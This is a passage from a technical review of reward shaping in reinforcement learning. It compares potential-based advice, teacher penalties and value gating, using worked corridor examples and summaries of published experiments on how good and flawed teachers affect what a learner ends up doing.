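It also shows that the theorem guarantees little about learning speed. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the learner has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the length of the search grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while optimistic starting values keep it polynomial if the environment has no randomness. A badly chosen potential can therefore make the best policy very hard to find, even though it leaves that policy unchanged.

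The equivalence is not guaranteed when the learner doesn't store its values in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so changing its weights to raise one value changes others too. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may help here, because the potential can distinguish states that the learner's own representation does not. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for nonlinear function approximation, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the values. In a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko that Bahrpeyma cites, adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked for neural networks, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory.

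### What the converse rules out

Reid's penalties are not changes in potential, so the second half of the theorem applies to them. To see why that half holds, suppose two routes of equal length lead from one state to another, and the advice along one totals 4 more than along the other. There could then be a task where the route with less advice is better by 2. The advice would outweigh the difference, and the learner would take the wrong route. To be safe in every task, the advice must have the same total along both routes, and this requirement leads to the potential form.

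Ng and colleagues proved the converse for a designer who knows nothing about where actions lead, so that any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more. In a grid world, for instance, they know that the learner can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds with this kind of partial knowledge. It is enough that, whenever a state has two possible successors, the learner might be able to choose between them by taking different actions.

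Other advice terms can still be harmless in particular cases, because the guarantee has to cover every task reward and environment that the designer cannot rule out. Many more changes are safe in a single known environment. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these include multiplying the reward by a positive number and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Both will be useful for the proportional penalty, since a teacher's table describes one particular environment.

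### Potentials for actions

A penalty judges an action, while a potential judges a state. In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of state and action, in two versions. *Look-ahead* advice uses the next pair, the form that Brys and colleagues later adopted:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$$

*Look-back* advice uses the previous pair, written here with a minus sign as subscript:

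$$F = \Phi(s,a)-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{-},a_{-})$$

With look-ahead advice, the intermediate terms cancel as before, but the remaining term, −Φ(s₀, a₀), depends on the learner's choice of a₀. The value of each action under the shaped reward is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted depends on the action.

Suppose the teacher in the corridor uses its own correct value table as the potential. An action's shaped value is its original value minus its potential, so in cell 2 it is −1 + 1 = 0 for going right, −2 + 2 = 0 for staying and −3 + 3 = 0 for going left. The shaped values therefore no longer distinguish between the actions. If the designer doubles the potentials to strengthen the advice, the shaped values become 1 for right, 2 for staying and 3 for left, and a learner that picks the action with the highest value moves away from the goal.

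The learner therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, by taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is now the learner's table entry under the shaped reward. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restates this as a condition of the 1999 guarantee. At the start, when the table holds only zeros, the learner chooses by Φ alone, so it follows the teacher from its first move. But putting advice in the reward is then less convenient, because the designer also has to change how the learner selects actions.

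Look-back advice avoids that change. Its terms cancel except for the previous pair's potential, divided by γ, which is subtracted. That pair is already fixed when the learner chooses its next action, so the subtraction is the same for every action and cannot favour one of them. But the reward now depends on the previous pair, which the current state may not contain. A table of values averages over the different ways of arriving in a state, and those change as the policy changes.

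Look-back advice resembles a penalty that is later cancelled. If Φ is −10 for a bad action and 0 for everything else, the learner loses 10 when it takes the bad action and receives 10/γ one step later, which discounts to exactly 10 at the time of the bad action. If the action ends the episode, the cancelling reward has to come immediately. Reid's penalties use the same judgement but are never cancelled, so they stay in the return.

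### What a fixed penalty does to the ranking

Under the any-but-best schedule, the learner loses C each time it departs from the teacher's choice. Let J be a policy's expected task return, and let D be the expected number of departures, with a departure after t steps counted as γ^t. Then

$$\text{shaped return} = J - C\,D$$

If the teacher is optimal, its policy has the highest J and a D of zero, so no other policy can have a higher shaped return, whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty can still reorder the policies below the best one, because it is the same for every mistake, however much the mistake lowers the task return. In the corridor, a learner that steps left from cell 2 three times before finishing has a task return of −9, and one that stays put four times has −7. With C at 10, their shaped returns are −39 and −47, so the policy with the lower task return has the higher shaped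 return.

If the teacher isn't optimal, a better policy has a higher shaped return than the teacher's only when its gain in task return exceeds C × D. Suppose that after the teacher has finished training, someone adds an action to the corridor that leads straight from cell 0 to cell 3 with a reward of −1. The last step, from cell 3 into the goal, still has a reward of 0, so the best return from cell 0 rises from −3 to −1. But taking the shortcut is a departure, so its shaped return is −1 − C. This beats the teacher's route only if C is below 2. With C at 10, the shortcut's shaped return is −11, compared with −3 for the teacher's route. Where each step has a reward of −1, as in Reid's hunting game without discounting, a weight of 10 means that each departure must save more than ten steps on average to raise the shaped return.

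The worst-only schedule has the same formula, except that D counts only the actions at the bottom of the teacher's ranking. A policy that improves on the teacher by taking actions the teacher ranks in the middle incurs no penalty for them.

### What a proportional penalty does to the ranking

The proportional penalty takes a little more algebra. Let Q(s, a) be the teacher's table and V(s) its highest entry in state s, with V equal to zero at terminal states. The advice term is C[Q(s, a) − V(s)]. Now define the *Bellman residual* of a step as the mismatch between what the step brought, as the teacher values it, and what the teacher's table gave for the action:

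$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

Solving for Q(s, a) and substituting it into the advice term gives

$$C\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)] = C\,r + C\,[\gamma V(s')-V(s)] - C\,\delta$$

The penalty is therefore an extra copy of the task reward, multiplied by C, plus potential-based shaping with CV as the potential, minus C times the residual. Over an episode the potentials cancel, which leaves

$$\text{shaped return} = (1+C)\,J - C\,V(s_0) - C\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\delta_t\Big]$$

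We can check the formula in the corridor with C = 1. A learner that starts in cell 0 and steps left once from cell 2 before walking to the goal has a task return of −5. The teacher's table is correct, so every residual is zero, and the formula gives 2 × (−5) + 3 = −7. Adding the rewards directly also gives −7, from −5 in task reward and −2 for the penalised step. The straight walk scores −3 with or without the penalty, so the penalty widens the gap between the two walks from 2 to 4.

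When the residuals average zero for every action, the shaped return is the task return multiplied by 1 + C, plus a constant. The penalty then preserves the ranking of all policies, which the fixed penalty doesn't do even with an optimal teacher. Because only the average matters, noise from the prey's random moves in the hunting game doesn't change the ranking.

However, this condition is demanding. A table whose residuals average zero for every action in every state solves the Bellman optimality equation, and with discounting the only solution is the table of optimal values. The formula therefore gives a complete guarantee only for a teacher that has already solved the task.

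With any other teacher, the residuals favour the actions that the teacher overrates. Suppose the teacher in the corridor wrongly gives staying in cell 2 a value of −1, the same as going right. The residual for staying is then −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the penalty disappears. With C at 1, a learner that stays once has a shaped return of −4, instead of the −5 it would have with a correct teacher. The learner gets no bonus, since the penalty can never be positive, but it avoids a penalty that other mistakes of the same size receive.

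Underrating a good action can do more damage. If the teacher's table has an entry of −5 for the shortcut, left over from a poor early guess, the residual is −1 + 0 + 5 = 4, and the shaped return for taking the shortcut is −1 − 2C. The shortcut then beats the teacher's route only if C is below 1, a stricter limit than the 2 under the fixed penalty. With C at 10, the shortcut scores −21.

A higher weight is nonetheless less dangerous here than with a fixed penalty. C multiplies the residuals, but 1 + C multiplies the task return, so the two grow together. If no action's average residual is larger than ε in either direction, two policies can change places only when their task returns differ by less than

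$$\frac{2C}{1+C}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This stays below 2ε/(1 − γ) however large C becomes. When γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, that bound is 2, so a policy that is better by 2 or more stays better at any weight. The fixed penalty has no such bound, because C × D grows with C while J stays the same.

The teacher's mistake about the shortcut would not matter if the designer used the same table as a potential. Cell 0 has a value of −3 and cell 3 a value of 0, so the shortcut earns −1 in task reward and 3 in advice, a total of 2. Going right earns −1 + 1 = 0, so the learner does best by taking the shortcut.

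## How does the learner's behaviour change during training?

The formulas for the shaped return identify the best policy, but a learner follows worse policies for most of its training. The same advice term can help the learner at first and hinder it later, and Reid's hunting game shows both effects.

### A fast start and an early plateau

Reid compared each penalised learner with plain Q-learning, using the settings already described and a penalty weight of 10.

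Under the any-but-best schedule, the learner improved very quickly but levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes, and plain Q-learning had overtaken it by the end. The worst-only schedule sped up learning less, but the learner performed better than the teacher at every episode. Under the proportional schedule, the learner's curve stayed below the teacher's throughout. Reid doesn't say what the vertical axis measures but treats the lower curve as a good result, so the axis probably shows the number of steps to catch the prey.

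An untrained learner can't outperform a fully trained teacher in its first episode. The teacher was once a plain Q-learner, so Reid is presumably comparing the two learning curves at the same episode number. If so, much of the learner's lead is a head start, and it's unclear how far its final policy improved on the teacher's.

Reid attributes the plateau to the teacher, which keeps penalising small departures from its policy, including improvements. This fits the earlier calculation that, with C at 10, each departure has to save more than ten steps on average. Few single moves in a small grid can do that, so the learner ends up imitating the teacher.

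This explains why the learner couldn't overtake its teacher, but not why it finished behind plain Q-learning, the method the teacher learned by. That probably happened because Reid froze the teacher's table. When a bad entry makes a plain Q-learner waste steps, the entry's value falls and the learner soon tries something else. The bad entries in the frozen table never change, and the learner loses 10 every time it avoids one.

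### Larger penalties

Reid also varied the weight C. Under one of the two fixed schedules, larger weights sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy, and the order of the learning curves reversed at around 15,000 episodes. Under the other fixed schedule and the proportional one, larger weights sped up learning with no visible harm later.

The paper is inconsistent about which fixed schedule had the reversal. The main text gives worst-only, but the graph's caption gives any-but-best. The caption is almost certainly right. Reid explains that the other schedule did no late harm because a fairly good learner rarely takes the worst possible action, so the penalties die out. That explanation only makes sense if the other schedule is worst-only. A late reversal under any-but-best also matches the plateau in the main experiment.

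In the any-but-best runs, the largest weight looked best at 10,000 episodes but led to the worst final policy. The speed-up excludes the teacher's own 20,000 episodes, so the method saves training only if the teacher already exists or can be used for several learners.

The evidence comes from one author's experiments with a table-based learner in one small game. Reid doesn't report the size of the grid, the exploration rate, the number of runs or any error bars, so small differences late in training could be due to chance. The early speed-up is more credible because it appears under all three penalty schedules. But a variant that also rewarded the learner for agreeing with the teacher badly impaired learning.

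### Why early learning is faster

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the speed-up using the *reward horizon*, their term for roughly how many decisions a learner has to make before it can reliably tell from the rewards whether the first decision was right.

In the sparse version of the corridor, the reward horizon from cell 0 is four steps, because nothing distinguishes the actions until the learner reaches the goal. With three actions per step, there are 3⁴ = 81 sequences to compare. Using the teacher's value as a potential reduces the horizon to one step, so there are only three options to compare. Laud and DeJong's definition also requires clear feedback, meaning that the gap between the best option and its competitors must be large enough relative to the random variation in returns.

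A simple algorithm can provably learn a nearly optimal policy in a time that grows exponentially with the reward horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. Apart from the horizon, the learning time depends on the number of states that a good policy is likely to visit. A corridor with a thousand side passages need not take longer to learn than one without them if the rewards quickly indicate the right direction.

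They also tested the effect of delay with ordinary Q-learning, on a simulated two-legged walker that had to walk as far as possible in about 30 actions. Some learners received an advice term after every action, others received its average every five or fifteen actions, and the rest received none. The table gives the number of episodes before the average distance reached 11 metres, based on ten runs per condition.

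| Advice arrives | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The same function produced the advice each time, so the differences come from how the advice was delivered. Part of the effect may come from averaging, since the learner can't tell from a single number for fifteen actions which of them were useful. But even advice given twice per episode reduced training time by about a third.

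Delay mattered much more here than in Vastola and Rajan's model, where adding time steps had little effect. Their model averages out the noise of individual episodes, while the walker had to learn from one episode at a time.

Work on other algorithms also supports this explanation. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) proves that shaping can help an algorithm that explores by adding bonuses to actions it is uncertain about. Good advice lets the algorithm ignore large parts of the state space, so its training time depends less on the number of states and the length of the task. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) tests a measure of how far ahead a learner has to search before estimates from random play are good enough to choose an action. Changes in this measure accurately predicted how much potential-based shaping would alter the amount of experience practical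 algorithms needed.

### Advice before the first mistake

A penalty can only correct an action after the learner has tried it. If the learner's table starts at zero, its first choice in every state is arbitrary, however much the teacher knows.

Look-ahead and look-back advice differ in whether they can guide that first choice. Either can use the teacher's state values or advantages as the potential, which gives four combinations.

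In the corridor, a look-ahead learner that uses advantages as the potential adds 0 to its entry for going right, −1 for staying and −2 for going left (−1 in cell 0) before it chooses. It therefore walks straight to the goal in its first episode.

The learner goes right at first, but it doesn't keep doing so. Every step has a reward of −1, so the entries for going right fall as the learner uses them, while the entries for untried actions stay at zero. With a step size of 0.5, the entry for going right in cell 0 is −1.5 after three straight walks. Staying now scores 0 − 1 = −1, which is higher, so the learner tries it. If the potential is instead the teacher's full table of action values, the correct shaped values are all zero. The learner's table is then correct from the start, and the learner has no reason to leave the route.

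Under look-back advice, the learner chooses using its table alone, so it has to try staying before it can learn that staying is a mistake. State values don't help with the first choice under either method, because they are the same for every action in a state. The learner sees the change in value as soon as it moves with look-ahead advice, and one step later with look-back advice.

### The learner's starting values

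Even perfect advice can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Optimal moves had a shaped reward of 0, and all other moves had a lower one. When every entry in the learner's value table started at 1 or at −1, the learner hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When the entries started at 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to become consistent. Starting them just below 0 removed this delay.

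The reason is that a learner compares each action it tries with the ones it hasn't. If every entry starts at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an action's entry only if

$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

In the sparse version of the corridor with γ at 0.9, the shaped rewards in cell 2 are 0 for going right, −0.09 for staying and −0.171 for going left. If Q₀ is 1, the threshold is 0.1. All three rewards are below it, so each action's entry falls when the learner tries it, even the one for going right, and the learner keeps testing the alternatives.

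If Q₀ is −1, the threshold is −0.1, and staying now beats it. A learner that happens to stay first therefore finds staying better than expected and repeats it. Its entry for staying rises towards −0.9, and it moves on only if it takes a different action at random. If Q₀ is slightly below 0, only the right action beats the threshold, and the learner prefers it after one try.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about learners that usually take the action with the highest entry. For these learners, the effect of shaping depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potentials.

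Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This shifts the reward for each ordinary step by the same amount, b, without changing which states the advice favours. The right shift depends on the task reward and the starting values. With a reward of −1 per step and starting values of zero, b should be 1, so that an ordinary step no longer looks like a loss.

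In a grid where the only reward was for reaching the goal, only the shift in potentials that matched the starting values led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift produced some very fast runs and others that never learned the route. This shift made the potentials large and negative, so the learner received a large positive reward whenever an episode ended, even when the program had cut the episode off after 250 steps. Some learners kept returning to a cell where an episode had been cut off.

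### Tests with neural networks

The starting values of a neural network are harder to control, and a state's value can change before the learner visits it. In ten training runs per setting, Müller and Kudenko still found that the shift mattered for DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, which has a reward of −1 per step, they used the car's speed as the potential. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task, and a shift of 1 worked best, as the theory predicts. In Cart Pole, where the learner balances a pole and earns +1 per step, shifts of zero or below improved on training without advice, while positive shifts left performance close to zero. Both potentials were simple rules written by people, so neither experiment tested a trained teacher.

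*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* comes closer to Reid's setup. The teacher was a program that had already trained for 100 episodes on the network-defence task. The learner received an extra reward of 2.5 for taking the action the teacher recommended, or 1 for choosing a different action on the recommended machine. The experimenters either stopped this bonus at episode 40 or reduced it gradually. They averaged ten runs of 500 episodes and found no noticeable improvement over training without a teacher. All versions ended with a reward of about 60.

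The same teacher was much more useful when its recommendations went directly into the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. Each update then made the learner more likely to choose the recommended action, even if it hadn't tried it. These learners reached the teacher's level by about episode 20. Learners without a teacher took until episode 110 to reach that level, and caught up completely by about episode 180. Blocking actions that the teacher didn't recommend gave good results from the first episodes, but performance dropped when the teacher's help ended.

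Reward advice may still be useful with neural networks even though the bonus failed here, because the paper reports only one pair of bonus sizes and the learner had only about five rounds of training before the abrupt stop. But the loss worked within a similarly short period. A reward takes effect only after the learner tries the recommended action, and even then it is only one of the things that affect the return.

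Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, ran a larger test without an outside teacher. Their potential is the learner's own current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a scale η, so it changes throughout training. They trained DQN on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs for each game and scale. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human benchmark. With the best scale for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six.

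Choosing the best of six scales for each game after seeing the results makes the improvement look larger than it would be for a new game. The best overall scale, around 2, was also far outside the range covered by the convergence proof, which allows scales only up to about 0.005 with the discount factor of 0.99 used in these games. Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the learner's stability relates to how quickly an advice term changes.

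It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from shaping. For a simpler learning rule, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that their method has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same factor. With a scale of η = 2, that would triple the step size. The learners with and without shaping had the same nominal step size, so the unshaped ones might have closed some of the gap with a larger one.

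In Müller and Kudenko's 2026 robot experiments, the advice brings in outside knowledge from a model that handles images and text and compares pictures of the scene. With only the sparse task reward, many runs never reached the goal by chance and so learned nothing. Using the learned scores as a potential sped up learning on all the tasks, though only slightly on two where the model's comparisons were no better than guessing. On button pressing, it even outperformed a detailed reward written by people. The experimenters ran each method five times per task.

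For opening a window or a microwave, adding the scores directly to the reward worked about as well as using the potential. But it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner or use a light switch, where mistakes in the scores could make the learner settle on a worse policy.

To see when errors matter, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a chosen fraction of the time, and trained 20 learners to open a door at each level of accuracy. Potentials based on answers that were right 60% of the time were enough to speed up learning. When fewer than half the answers were right, the learners tended to do worse at first than learners with only the task reward. But they eventually did better than learners with only the task reward, even when every answer was wrong, perhaps because the wrong advice still made them explore more. The order was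 reversed under Reid's any-but-best schedule, where the advice helped at first and hurt later.

*Reward-Aware Trajectory Shaping for Few-step Visual Generation* (2026) tries to prevent a similar late plateau in image generation. It trains a model to produce images in a few steps under a teacher model's guidance, and warns that constant guidance can limit the learner to the teacher's level. The guidance is part of the loss, with a weight that depends on how a separate model scores the two models' images. The weight is close to 1 when the teacher's image scores much higher, is one half when the scores are equal, and falls towards 0 as the learner's score rises above the teacher's. The learner can then keep improving after it surpasses the teacher, as long as the scoring model ranks the images correctly.

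## What happens when the teacher is wrong or weaker than the learner could become?

Reid's penalty for choosing any action but the teacher's best seems to have kept the learner close to its teacher's level. A worse teacher can make the learner prefer a disaster it would have avoided on its own.

### A corridor with a pit

Suppose cell 0 of the corridor becomes a pit and the learner now starts in cell 1. Stepping into the pit ends the episode with a reward of −15. Going right is still the best choice, with a return of −2. But the teacher wrongly believes that stepping into the pit earns a reward of 1, so it prefers left in cells 1 and 2, and right only in cell 3.

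| Cell | Teacher's estimate | Actual return from obeying the teacher | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −15 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −16 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the any-but-best schedule with C = 10, the route to the goal departs from the teacher's choice twice, so its total is −2 − 20 = −22. The route into the pit incurs no penalty for departing from the teacher's choice and totals −15. The learner therefore does best by falling into the pit, even though it receives the pit's full negative reward every time. The two routes are equal when 2 + 2C = 15, so the learner switches to the pit once C exceeds 6.5.

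With the proportional penalty, the pit becomes the better choice once C is above about 4.3, an even lower threshold. The teacher rates going right 2 below its top-rated action in cell 1 and 1 below it in cell 2, so the route to the goal totals −2 − 3C. By the residual formula, the teacher overrates the step into the pit by 16.

The same mistaken values don't cause this harm when they are used as a potential. The step from cell 1 to cell 2 lowers the potential from 1 to 0, and later steps leave it at 0, so the route to the goal totals −3. Stepping into the pit also lowers the potential by 1, for a total of −16. The route to the goal is still better by 13, as it was without advice.

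### Copying a teacher that makes mistakes

In 2019, Czarnecki and colleagues tested flawed teachers on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. Each world was a 20-by-20 grid with walls, penalties and exits worth between −10 and +10. Each teacher was a trained Q-learner whose preferred action the experimenters had changed in 25% of states.

Learners that simply copied the teacher's choices ended with about 2 to 4 points. They improved at first and then declined as they reproduced the teacher's mistakes more exactly. A wrong move can send the learner straight back to the cell it came from. An exact copy will probably go back and forth between the two cells until chance moves it elsewhere, whereas a rough copy soon tries something different.

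Adding the task reward to the copying objective raised the score to about 6.5. The best result, about 7, came from *value gating*, in which the learner copies the teacher only in states where the teacher's return is higher than its own. Czarnecki and colleagues describe 7 points as the teacher's full performance, which presumably means its score before they introduced the mistakes.

In the pit corridor, a learner that moves at random has an expected return of −14.75 from cell 1, −12.5 from cell 2 and −7.25 from cell 3. In cells 1 and 2, this is better than the return from obeying the teacher, so the gate opens only in cell 3, where the teacher is right.

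The gate has to use the teacher's actual returns, which Czarnecki and colleagues estimated by running each altered teacher 100 times. If it used the teacher's own estimates of 1, 0 and 0, it would be open in cells 1 and 2 however well the learner did, because no policy can earn the estimated returns there.

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a related gate to decide when a teacher should take over a simulated car. In some earlier methods, the teacher takes over whenever the learner's action differs too much from the teacher's. If the teacher tends to stay behind slow vehicles, a learner under that rule can never overtake. With the newer gate, the teacher takes over only when its expected return exceeds that of the learner's proposed action by a set margin, or when several estimates of the return differ widely.

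This method reached similar performance within 200,000 steps whether the teacher was strong, medium or weak, and its learners surpassed the weaker teachers. Two older methods stayed close to the level of the medium and weak teachers. Xue and colleagues ran each method only four times, but the difference was large.

Their gate could still fail in the pit corridor, because it values the learner's action as if the teacher made every later decision. Going right from cell 1 and then following the teacher returns −17, while going left returns −15. If the margin is below 2, the teacher takes over at the start of each episode and leads the learner into the pit. Czarnecki and colleagues' gate avoids this because it compares the teacher's return with that of the learner's whole policy.

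### Matching the teacher, improving on it and solving the task

When training converges perfectly, copying produces the teacher's policy, including its mistakes, while value gating guarantees a final return at least as high as the teacher's.

The learner can instead *bootstrap* from the teacher's values, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the teacher's actual return from the next state. This also guarantees at least the teacher's return, and it improves on the teacher wherever one different action, followed by the teacher's usual behaviour, would do better. In cell 2 of the pit corridor, going right gives −1 + 0 = −1 and going left gives −16, so the learner goes right instead of copying the teacher. In cell 1, going right gives −1 − 16 = −17, so the learner still chooses the pit, which gives −15.

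Only the potential keeps the original task as the objective.

| Method | Guaranteed return after convergence | Return from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The teacher's | −15 |
| Value gating | At least the teacher's | −15 or better |
| Bootstrapping | At least the teacher's | −15 |
| Teacher's values as a potential | The best possible | −2 |

Czarnecki and colleagues compared ways of learning from a teacher in a corridor where the learner starts in the middle, with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left. In the main experiment, each end was five steps away. When the teacher always went right, the methods that copied it reached the best score very quickly. Using the teacher's values as a potential was much slower, though still faster than learning without a teacher.

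With an adversarial teacher that always went left, every copying method failed. Bootstrapping improved on the teacher but didn't solve the task. The learner with the potential still learned to go right, but it isn't clear how misleading the potential's advice was. The paper describes this teacher's values as adversarial, but its printed formula sets them equal to the good teacher's.

The comparison shows that when the teacher is excellent, copying it speeds up learning more than the method with the stronger guarantee does. But if the designer doesn't know that the teacher is excellent, copying it risks producing a learner that can't recover from the teacher's errors.

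### Bad advice still costs time

A potential from the worst possible teacher penalises every action except the worst one, which Czarnecki and colleagues expect to slow training significantly.

The pit corridor shows this delay. Suppose the learner's table starts at zero, the step size is 0.5, and the learner tries each action in cell 1 once. Without advice, the entries for staying and going right are both −0.5. With the teacher's mistaken potential, the entry for staying is −0.5 but the entry for going right is −1, so the learner at first prefers to stay. If the teacher's values had been correct, the entry for going right would have been 0. The misled learner will recover with more experience, but in a large task it may run out of training time first.

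Mildly wrong advice can be harder to reject than hostile advice. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a program on a grid where the goal was worth 100 but the advice led to an easier exit worth 5. At the start of each episode, the program chose between following the advice and following the policy it had learned from the task reward. With a simple rule that usually picked whichever option had earned more so far, it kept following the advice, because the exit was easy to find and the learned policy hadn't yet had time to improve. Hostile advice is less of a problem for this rule because it earns little from the beginning.

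Two other rules, which predicted how much each option would improve with practice, did recover the route to the goal. In Satsangi and Behboudian's pole-balancing experiment, advice from a teacher trained almost to completion sped up learning. This seems to contradict their argument that even nearly optimal advice will only distract a learner.

### How far ahead the learner has to look

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy only if the learner counts all later rewards. Counting them all makes the advice safe, but the learner still has to solve the original long problem. If the teacher's values are exactly right, the learner can ignore everything after the next step, as in the original corridor. With a good but imperfect teacher, a designer might therefore let the learner plan a limited number of steps before relying on the teacher's value estimate.

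In the pit corridor, how many steps the learner must look ahead depends on the teacher's error. With the teacher's actual returns, a learner in cell 1 that looks one step ahead chooses the pit. A learner that looks two steps ahead finds that it can reach cell 3, where the teacher behaves correctly, for a total of −2.

With the teacher's mistaken estimates, the learner has to look further ahead. If it looks one step ahead from cell 1, it counts the real −15 for the pit, −1 + 0 = −1 for going right and −1 + 1 = 0 for staying. It therefore stays, and it makes the same choice at every later step. If it looks three steps ahead, staying and walking to the goal tie at −2. If it looks four steps ahead, walking to the goal is better, at −2 against −3 for staying.

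Sun and colleagues worked out this trade-off in 2018. Suppose the teacher's value is within ε of the best possible value in every state, and the learner always plans k steps ahead before adding the teacher's value. Their proof shows that the learner's policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon$$

The teacher's value enters only after k steps of discounting, so its errors count for less as k grows. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 1, the limit falls quickly:

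| Steps planned | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.3 |

A one-step learner can lose that much. Sun and colleagues construct a task with two rows of states, one with a cost of 0 per step and the other with a cost of 1, where the learner can enter either row at each move. The teacher estimates a future cost of about 0.5 for both rows, but puts the costly row slightly lower. The teacher's error is only about 0.5 in each state, yet a one-step learner chooses the costly row every time. With γ at 0.9, the learner's total discounted cost is 9, or 18 times the teacher's error. These are worst cases, so a longer horizon may not help in every task.

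Sun and colleagues estimated values from recordings of an expert, used them as the potential, and varied the planning horizon, with 25 runs per setting. On several simulated robots with continuous movements, a learner with a one-step horizon learned very little, because the recordings covered only a small part of what the robots could do. To perform well, the learner needed a horizon of around 20–30% of the episode.

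### A shorter horizon through discounting

A designer can also shorten the horizon gradually, as Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do by lowering the discount factor. Their method multiplies γ by a number λ between 0 and 1 and uses the teacher's value h to replace the later rewards that now count for less:

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

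When λ is 0, the learner considers only the immediate reward and the teacher's value for the next state. When λ is 1, the teacher has no influence and the learner trains on the original task. Training starts with a lower λ and raises it as the learner gains experience, so the learner can eventually correct for the teacher's errors.

The loss in the original task then has two parts. One comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and this tends to be smaller when λ is low because short tasks need less experience. The other is the bias from trusting the teacher. If the teacher's values are within ε of the best ones, after adding any constant, the bias is at most

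$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

With γ at 0.9, the bound is 100ε when λ is 0, about 30ε when λ is 0.5 and about 2ε when λ is 0.95. It is loose at both ends of λ's range. When λ is 0, the learner faces the same one-step problem that Sun and colleagues studied, where the loss can't exceed 18ε, and the true bias is zero when λ is 1.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs each. It usually learned faster than a standard algorithm, though the gain was small on one task, and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. On a hopping robot, the method did best with λ kept near 0.95, and performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98. This suggests that the shorter horizon caused at least part of the improvement. They tuned the λ schedule for every task and teacher, so a designer who can't do that may gain less.

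Adding the same values as an ordinary potential, at the full horizon, worked worse than using no advice. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite with a different learning algorithm. Cheng and colleagues think the potential hurt performance partly because it changes the scale of the rewards, which their algorithm is very sensitive to.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) finds a similar effect when a learner that can't observe the full state is misled by its own value estimates. A setting, also called λ, controls how long the learner counts observed costs before it substitutes an estimate. In the example analysed, the harm hardly changed until λ reached 0.95, then disappeared by 0.99. The safe value of λ depends on how long past events continue to matter in the environment.

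### Overrated and underrated states

How useful a teacher's values are depends on the direction of their errors as well as the size. Cheng and colleagues use a small chain of cells to show that a worse performer can be a better teacher. A nearby reward lies to the left, but the best policy goes right, through a step with a negative reward. One teacher supplies the values of a short-sighted policy that takes the nearby reward, and the other supplies those of a random policy, which earns even less from the starting cell. The random policy's values are more useful because they rise in the same direction as the best policy's. With them, the learner finds the best policy at a λ of 0.5 or lower, whereas with the short-sighted policy's values it fails at 0.5.

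They also give a test for values that are safe to rely on. A state's value should be no higher than what the learner could get by taking its best action there and then collecting the teacher's value for the next state. The pit teacher fails this test in cell 1, where its estimate is 1 but the most the learner can get is 0, by staying. Consistently pessimistic values pass. If a teacher passes, underrating a state creates bias only if that state is on the best route.

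In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) give the learner predictions of the optimal action values and require the prediction for the best action in each state to be at least its true value. The learner can then spend less time on every action whose predicted value is below the true value of the best one. It has to test the overrated actions, but it lowers their predicted values as evidence comes in. If the prediction instead underrates the best action, a learner that trusts it might choose the second-best action indefinitely.

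The two results are consistent because the learners use the advice differently. Cheng and colleagues' learner uses the teacher's values in place of later rewards, so it can be drawn to an overrated state as long as λ stays low. Golowich and Moitra's learner checks the predictions against experience, so overrating an action only slows it down. Underrating the best route is harmful in both cases.

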